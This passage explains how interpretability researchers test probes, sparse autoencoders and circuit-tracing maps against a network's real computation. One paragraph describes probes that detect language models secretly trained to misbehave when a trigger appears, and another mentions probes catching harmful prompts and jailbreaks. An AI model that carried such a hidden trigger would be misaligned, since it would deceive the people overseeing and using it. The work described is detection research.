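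Heap and colleagues did find that latents respond to different things in trained and random networks. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew with depth, which is expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In random networks it stayed low, so many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that is active only on the word "river" is easy to explain, and an SAE can learn it from an untrained network because the network's activations still preserve which token was given as input. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline. If a probe performs better on a trained network than on a random one, that is evidence that training made the property easier to read, but not that the network uses it.

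### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes only properties that help with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

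Much of this came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already contained grammatical information from earlier training. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% for both kinds of training data, still above chance.

Ravichander and colleagues used a synthetic task to remove the remaining complications of real language. A network received two strings of the letters a and b and decided whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe detected c well above chance, although c was irrelevant to the task. Networks with lower-dimensional activations did the task equally well but gave lower probe accuracy, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity. The probes had a hidden layer and the networks were not transformers, so the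 exact accuracies may not carry over to linear probes on current models.

### Why training produces features that look useless

A language model trained to predict the next token might be expected to keep only what helps with that token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why it keeps more. They call a feature useless at a position if some optimal predictor of the next token doesn't compute it there. Training changes the weights along the gradient of the loss, and for any one activation they split this gradient into three parts:

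- The direct part passes through the activation to the prediction of the next token.
- The pre-cached part passes through the activation to predictions at later positions, which can read it through attention.
- The shared part doesn't pass through the activation. It comes from computations elsewhere that use the same weights, since a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

The three parts add up to the whole gradient. Rofin and colleagues separate them by recomputing the gradient while treating the activation as a constant, which removes everything that passed through it. To trace a feature's origin, they train a network and fit a linear probe to find the feature's direction. They then repeat the training with the same random seed and data order, and add up how far each part of each update moves the feature's value towards its value in the finished network.

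One toy task starts with random tokens and continues with tokens drawn from the most frequent ones so far. During the random stretch, knowing the most frequent token doesn't help predict the next one. Rofin and colleagues blocked the pre-cached part by stopping gradients between positions, and the shared part by using separate weights for the two halves of the sequence. In the random stretch, probes for the most frequent token did worst when both parts were blocked and improved when either was allowed.

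They next trained a transformer on random Othello games. They count a square as useless if it doesn't affect which moves are legal next. Probes could still predict the state of useless squares, but at every layer they did worse than on useful squares. For the useless squares, the 95% interval for the direct part's contribution included zero (−4.7 to 2.7), while the intervals for the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) and the shared part (2.9 to 9.9) were above zero.

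In small models trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached part raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but barely changed how well probes predicted parts of speech and other syntax. The models seem to learn simple grammar because it helps predict the next token. By contrast, probes for a token's position in the story came to depend on the pre-cached part during training.

These results partly explain the earlier finding that irrelevant properties can be decoded. They also make it harder to tell whether a network uses a feature. A pre-cached feature has no role in the next prediction but can matter several tokens later, and a shared feature may be useful only at other positions. An experiment that removes a feature and checks only the next token would miss both uses.

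### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues tested use by removing a property from an activation and running the rest of the network. If w is a probe's weight vector, the altered activation is

h′ = h − (wᵀh / ‖w‖²) w,

which is the same for all activations that differ only along w. One removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another direction. They therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what was left, and continued until the probe did no better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word from its altered last-layer activations, which have 768 entries.

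Removing many directions from an activation damages it, whatever those directions encode, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
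| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence that the network uses part-of-speech information, since removing random directions did much less harm. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags again and retrained the output step, accuracy recovered fully. The start of a phrase was clearly decodable, but removing that information did no harm. The result for grammatical relations shows little, because the procedure had removed almost the whole activation.

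BERT's accuracy was so high in this experiment because it had access to the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% after removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter slightly when BERT has to predict a hidden word. A finding that a network doesn't use a feature applies only to the task and the part of the network tested.

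Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removing a property (rank correlation 0.085), but they compared only six properties, too few to rule out even a fairly strong relation. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found, by contrast, that properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length, were more likely to guide a model's predictions.

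Recent experiments confirm that networks don't use all the information probes can decode, but they also show that networks use some of it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, the distance between brackets, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, while blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse. These results aren't quite comparable, because one intervention removed directions and the other blocked attention.

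*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B and splits its direction into SAE latents. It ranks the latents by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10. Deleting latents that ranked high on both changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Deleting the same number of latents that ranked high only for the probe changed it in 6%, and deleting random latents changed it in 1%. The probe-only latents had more effect than random ones, but the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which latents affected the answer.

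If removing the directions linked to a property doesn't change the network's behaviour, the network may still use that property. Barez and colleagues point out that another copy of the information or another route through the network can preserve the behaviour. Linear removal can also leave the property in a non-linear form that later layers can use. If removal causes damage, the damage may come from losing correlated properties that the same directions carried.

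### When a probe fails

Researchers disagree about what a failed probe shows. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. Ravichander and colleagues say more cautiously that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. But Barez and colleagues say it is inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a property isn't encoded. Barez and colleagues have the stronger case when the probe is linear and applied to an intermediate layer, because later layers are non-linear. For example, a later layer can compute the XOR of two bits even if no linear probe can read it from the intermediate layer.

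The property may also be encoded at a different token from the one probed. For example, a probe may be unable to read a sentence's topic at its first word, before the model has seen the rest. A probe trained on too few labelled examples can miss the property too, because a probe with more weights than examples can fit chance patterns in the training labels and then score near chance on new examples.

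In Braun's study, some of the models had been deliberately trained on the test items, yet the probe procedure found no significant difference between those items and unseen ones. The training may have left no linear trace, or the procedure may have been too noisy to detect one, since the correction for surface differences varied more than the random baseline did. A negative result is more convincing if the same probe, with the same number of examples, detects another property that is similarly rare and known to be present.

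### What probes are good for

A trained linear probe takes almost no extra compute to run, since it needs one dot product with an activation that the network computes anyway. Researchers can fit a separate probe at every layer and token position to find where a property becomes easy to read, as Alain and Bengio did for image classes.

A probe can also be used as a detector, without any claim about mechanism. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to recognise users asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. The linear probe was nearly perfect on test prompts from other datasets, which included jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) absent from the training data. Probes restricted to a few SAE latents did worse, although the researchers had expected them to generalise better. Reading only the marker at the end of the user's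 message worked about as well as searching all its tokens, which suggests that the model gathers this information there.

The team first had to remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as closing brackets, because a probe could have used them to tell the prompts apart. A detector can rely on a correlate of its target as long as the correlate is still present when the detector is used.

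The direction such a detector finds may have no special role in the network. Barez and colleagues describe a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) for models secretly trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Its direction was the difference in average activations between paired short dialogues, such as one in which the assistant says it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says it isn't. The probe detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, though it was built without any examples of the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to activations with and without the trigger being so far apart that many directions would separate them. Marks, commenting on the DeepMind results, argues that using a probe only as a classifier, without examining its direction, shouldn't count as interpretability.

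Even a very accurate detector gives many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million prompts, it flags 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Such a probe works best as a first filter, leaving about 1% of the prompts for a slower, more expensive check.

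## Checking the map with interventions

A held-out score tests the map on activations that the network produces without intervention. As in the common-cause example, a map can do well on these and still wrongly predict what happens when someone changes a feature. To check for this error, researchers can change one upstream feature and compare the result with the map's prediction. They can also replace part of the network with the map and measure how much worse the network performs. Instead of using regression, they can read the connections from the network's weights and check those with interventions.

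### Perturbing one feature

The perturbation test needs the fitted matrix B, the network, and text that the researcher did not use for fitting:

1. Run the network and record the downstream features at a chosen token.
2. Run it again, but add δ to one upstream feature at that token. If the feature is a direction of length 1, this means adding δ times the direction to the activation.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and subtract the downstream values of step 1 from the new ones. This gives the observed change.
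4. Compare it with the predicted change δB, where B here stands for the row of coefficients belonging to the perturbed feature.

The researcher repeats this for many tokens and for several values of δ, positive and negative. A simple score for agreement is

1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ observed²,

with both sums over all tokens, values of δ and downstream features. This resembles held-out R², but the baseline is a prediction of no change. If nothing downstream changes at all, the score is undefined, and the researcher can report the size of the predicted change instead.

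For example, suppose the network computes y = 0.5a + 0.2b + z. The upstream features are a and b, and z is content that the residual stream carries past them. Let a and z be independent with variance 1, and let b be a noisy copy of z, with noise of variance 0.25. With enough data, regressing y on a and b gives 0.5a + 1.0b, with an R² of 0.88. The coefficient on b is 1.0 instead of 0.2 because b also predicts z.

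| Change | Predicted change in y | Observed change in y | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to a | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Add 2 to b | 2.0 | 0.4 | −15 |

The map passes for a and fails for b, although both coefficients come from the same well-fitting regression. For b, the observed change is always a fifth of the predicted change, so their correlation over different values of δ is 1 and would not reveal the failure.

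Upstream features often overlap, so adding one feature's direction to the activation also changes the readings of other features. Predicting the downstream change therefore requires multiplying the whole vector of upstream changes by the full matrix B. For SAE pre-activations, using the whole vector also avoids the coefficient ambiguity described earlier.

If the downstream features are read from the whole residual stream, part of the agreement between the predicted and observed changes doesn't depend on the layers in between, because the stream carries the added vector past them. Subtracting the added vector's direct contribution from both changes leaves only the part due to the layers' response.

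### Where a single coefficient fails

A coefficient can correctly predict the average effect of an intervention but poorly predict its effect on individual tokens. For the earlier target max(0, z − 2), the best line has a slope of 0.023. Adding a very small δ to z changes the target by δ on 2.3% of tokens and doesn't change it on the rest, so the average change is 0.023δ, exactly as the regression predicts. But the agreement score, which compares individual tokens, is only 0.023.

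SAE latents seem to normally have effects that vary with context. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active latent in different contexts and recorded the change in the logits, the scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities. Few latents changed the logits in one consistent direction. Latents tied to fixed information, such as a fact, more often had structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Each row of B can represent only one direction, which is the same for every text.

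The sparsity step causes another kind of failure. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that, on five public pairs of top-k SAEs, setting one upstream latent to zero changed which downstream latents were selected in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change, on average. Reducing the upstream latent by only a tenth changed the selection in 19 to 25% of cases. With top-k latents as targets, a researcher should therefore use small values of δ or predict pre-activations instead.

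B may also contain no information about the change being tested. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) regresses a model's output on a latent and compares the change this implies with the effect of an actual intervention. In its evaluation, the typical steering edit (a vector added to push the model towards some behaviour) lay almost entirely outside the span of the observed activations. The data then do not constrain the slope in that direction, so any prediction for the edit comes from the fitting method.

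### Substituting the map for a component

Substitution tests the whole map at once. The researcher replaces a component's output with XB + c at every token, leaves the rest of the network alone, and measures how much worse it predicts text. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives the correct token at position i a probability of pᵢ, its perplexity over N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

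A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/40 would have a perplexity of 40, the same as guessing evenly among 40 tokens.

Whipp substituted the exact linear map for one feed-forward block at a time and measured perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text.

| Block (numbered from zero) | R² | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
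| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m, block 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.47 | 19 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

The map for block 0 of llama-160m explains 96% of the variance, but substituting it raises the model's perplexity from about 41 to about 117. The map for block 0 of GPT-2 explains only 79% and raises perplexity from about 64 to 67. Across the three GPT-2 blocks, maps with better fits raise perplexity less, as one would expect, but in llama-160m the two blocks with the highest R² have the largest increases. The large increase for llama-160m's block 0 isn't specific to Wikipedia, since the same experiment on *Moby-Dick* raised perplexity by 72.

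Per-feature R² doesn't explain the difference either, since its median is much higher for llama-160m's block 0 than for GPT-2's block 1, where the substitution barely degrades performance.

### Why small errors can be expensive

R² counts squared error equally in every direction of the output, but the later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. For a small error e in the activation, the change in the model's predictions is approximately

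½ eᵀGe,

where G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. The change here is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose a block's output has a variance of 99 along one direction, where G is 0.001, and a variance of 1 along another, where G is 1. A map that predicts the first direction perfectly but explains none of the variance in the second has an R² of 0.99 and an average G-weighted error of ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5. If a map instead predicts the second direction perfectly but misses a fifth of the variance in the first, its R² is only 0.80, but its average G-weighted error is ½ × 0.001 × 19.8, or about 0.01.

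*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested the formula by setting single SAE latents to zero in Pythia-410M. Across 303 such changes, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence. The latent's activation alone had a correlation of 0.896, so the size of a change matters a lot, but also accounting for its direction made the predicted ranking almost exact.

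Whipp's results are consistent with this explanation. When Whipp added 16 products to the linear map for block 0 of llama-160m, R² rose by only 0.002, about 5% of the variance the linear map had missed, but the increase in perplexity fell from 76 to 43. The products must have corrected errors that affected perplexity far more than expected from their share of the variance. Whipp suggests that the residual stream is sensitive to small disturbances in early layers, though GPT-2's early blocks show that this depends on the model.

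*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a more extreme result. Keeping only the eight of 768 directions with the most variance preserved 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

### Reading a substitution result

Substitution shows whether the later layers can use the map's output. It does not show that individual coefficients are right, because different matrices that make the same predictions raise perplexity by the same amount. The increase also has to be compared with a baseline, since an increase of 2.6 would be unimpressive if deleting the block raised perplexity by 3. The researcher can measure a baseline by replacing the block with its average output, then report what share of that increase the map prevents.

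When a substituted map is trained inside the network, the fair comparison is with the original block given the same training. After 200 training steps, GPT-2 with a linear map in block 1 had a perplexity 6.9 below that of the original model. But when Whipp trained the original block for the same 200 steps, perplexity fell by 20.7. GPT-2's training data left out Wikipedia, so both versions improved mostly by adapting to the new text.

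Substitutions that work well individually can also fail together. In Mistral 7B, *Variance Is Not Importance* replaced the last transformer layer, including attention, with a linear map, which raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151, and R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the sequence. Each replacement changes the inputs to the layers after it, so later maps receive activations unlike those in the original network, and the errors add up in the residual stream.

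A related mistake is to refit a readout after the substitution. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* points out that rotating an activation leaves every refitted ridge readout equally accurate, but the network's later weights are still fitted to the original coordinates, so the loss must be measured with the frozen network.

### Reading connections from weights

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) start from a transcoder, the sparse network described earlier that learns to imitate a feed-forward block, instead of regressing one feature on another. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated output of that layer's block and all later ones. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for the company's Claude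 3.5 Haiku.

To explain one output on one prompt, they substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward blocks. They hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values on that prompt and add constants that correct the transcoder's errors. The only non-linear steps left are the thresholds on the features. The link from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s on this prompt and wₛₜ adds up all the linear paths from the vector that s writes to the vector that t reads. For example, if s has an activation of 2 and the only path has a weight of 0.3, the link is 0.6. The links into a feature, including those from the input tokens and the correction terms, add up to its pre-activation.

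These links have no sampling error, and weight can't shift between correlated features as it can in a regression. If no path leads from s to t, the link is zero, however strongly the two are correlated. Links can also connect features at different token positions through attention, and computing them takes only one prompt.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that take both text and images as input, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator. In six comparisons in *DifFRACT*, transcoders matched or slightly outperformed SAEs with the same number of active features at reconstructing the blocks' outputs, even though the SAEs received those outputs as input.

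### What the replacement model leaves unexplained

The transcoder is itself a predictor fit to data, so a version of the original problem remains. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the network's. Theirs did have errors, and without the terms that correct for them, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced the model's top prediction on only 50% of test prompts, though the test excluded the prompts on which the model was most confident. The corrections appear in each prompt's graph as nodes with no inputs, so the graph doesn't show where their contribution comes from.

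Holding attention fixed also means the graph can't explain why the model attends where it does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks 1945 from three options as the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to features at that option's letter. It doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happens in the computation of where to attend. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) partly addresses this by using weights to estimate whether a feature affects where its position attends, or how much attention that position receives from later ones. It then tests these estimates with an intervention.

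Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs by removing features from the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Part of this agreement is guaranteed because the direct links follow from the weights when attention is held fixed. The removals are informative because they test whether effects pass from one feature to the next as the graph implies.

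They therefore also perturbed the original and replacement models in the same way and compared the changes. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4, which corresponds roughly to an agreement score of 0.6. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are better evidence for short steps than for long chains.

### Replications and fewer connections

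In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a task that researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress those before it. The cross-layer transcoder matched the model's token on 59% of tests and contained features that favour later years.

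But the picture was less clean than the known one. Some of the most influential features favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and one contributed only when the starting year was 11. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might remove some of the irrelevant ones.

Links computed for one prompt don't show how features connect in general. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated weights between features that do not depend on the prompt, but many of the large weights connected features that were never active together. They call this interference, and reduce it by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. This adjustment uses correlations in the data, which the original weights did not, but only to rescale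 connections that the weights already contain.

These adjusted weights carry some causal information. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that are both active on the word "green". Suppressing the first changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for green's code.

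Goel and colleagues had a language model predict which feature in each of ten groups of similar-looking features would affect the output. They measured the average rank it gave the right feature, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In this small test, adding the connections to the texts that most activated each feature modestly improved the average rank, from 0.457 to 0.381.

Another way to reduce interference is to train transcoders in which each feature can depend on only a limited set of earlier ones. In early trials on Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved with more connections, and many of the connections made sense. But the features that people could inspect still had around a hundred inputs each, and many other features were never active. Ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of inactive features, so the restriction was probably not the main cause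 of the inactivity.

### Activations outside their usual range

An intervention can create an activation that no text would produce. Suppose two upstream features, x₁ and x₂, are equal on all natural text, and a later neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so it is always zero on that text. Raising x₁ alone switches the neuron on, and the output may then change through a route that the network never normally uses.

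*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often move activations outside their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate hidden routes like the one above. The paper proposes a training loss that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such cases are hard to detect because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

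Large interventions make this more likely. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed, because each feature captured only part of a mechanism. Testing several sizes of δ can show whether an effect appears only far outside a feature's normal range. If it does, it is weak evidence about how the model behaves on ordinary text.

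### Compensation by other components

Removing a component can have little effect even if the network normally relies on it. Yavuz cites two examples from earlier work: backup attention heads that take over when researchers disable the main ones, and later layers that compensate for a removed layer. In the perturbation test, this compensation makes the observed change smaller than δB, so a correct coefficient can seem too large.

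After removing a feature, researchers can hold the later components at their original values, which prevents compensation and measures the direct effect, or let them recompute, which measures the total effect. A regression coefficient could agree with one effect and not the other, so researchers need to decide which one their claim is about. Removing several features together can reveal a backup that removing them one at a time misses.

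### Zeroing and resampling

The result of an intervention can depend on the value that replaces a feature. Yavuz gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect.

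The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, typically deviating by 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5. The answer depended on that steady level, but there was no sign that the neurons held information about a particular city. A linear regression on these questions would also attribute little of its prediction to them, because the constant c absorbs the contribution of a column that hardly varies. Zeroing a neuron tests whether the network needs its usual level, while resampling tests whether the network needs its variation between inputs, which is what a regression measures.

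The two methods sometimes agree. Yavuz selected neurons by zeroing on the two-step questions described earlier. In Qwen3-1.7B, giving these neurons values from an unrelated question did about as much damage as setting them to zero. Copying activations from an unrelated question into the neurons that had made the models prefer the intermediate answer still reduced the margin by about 85 to 92% in the three models, so part of the original effect came from disrupting the right answer, whatever the new activations contained.
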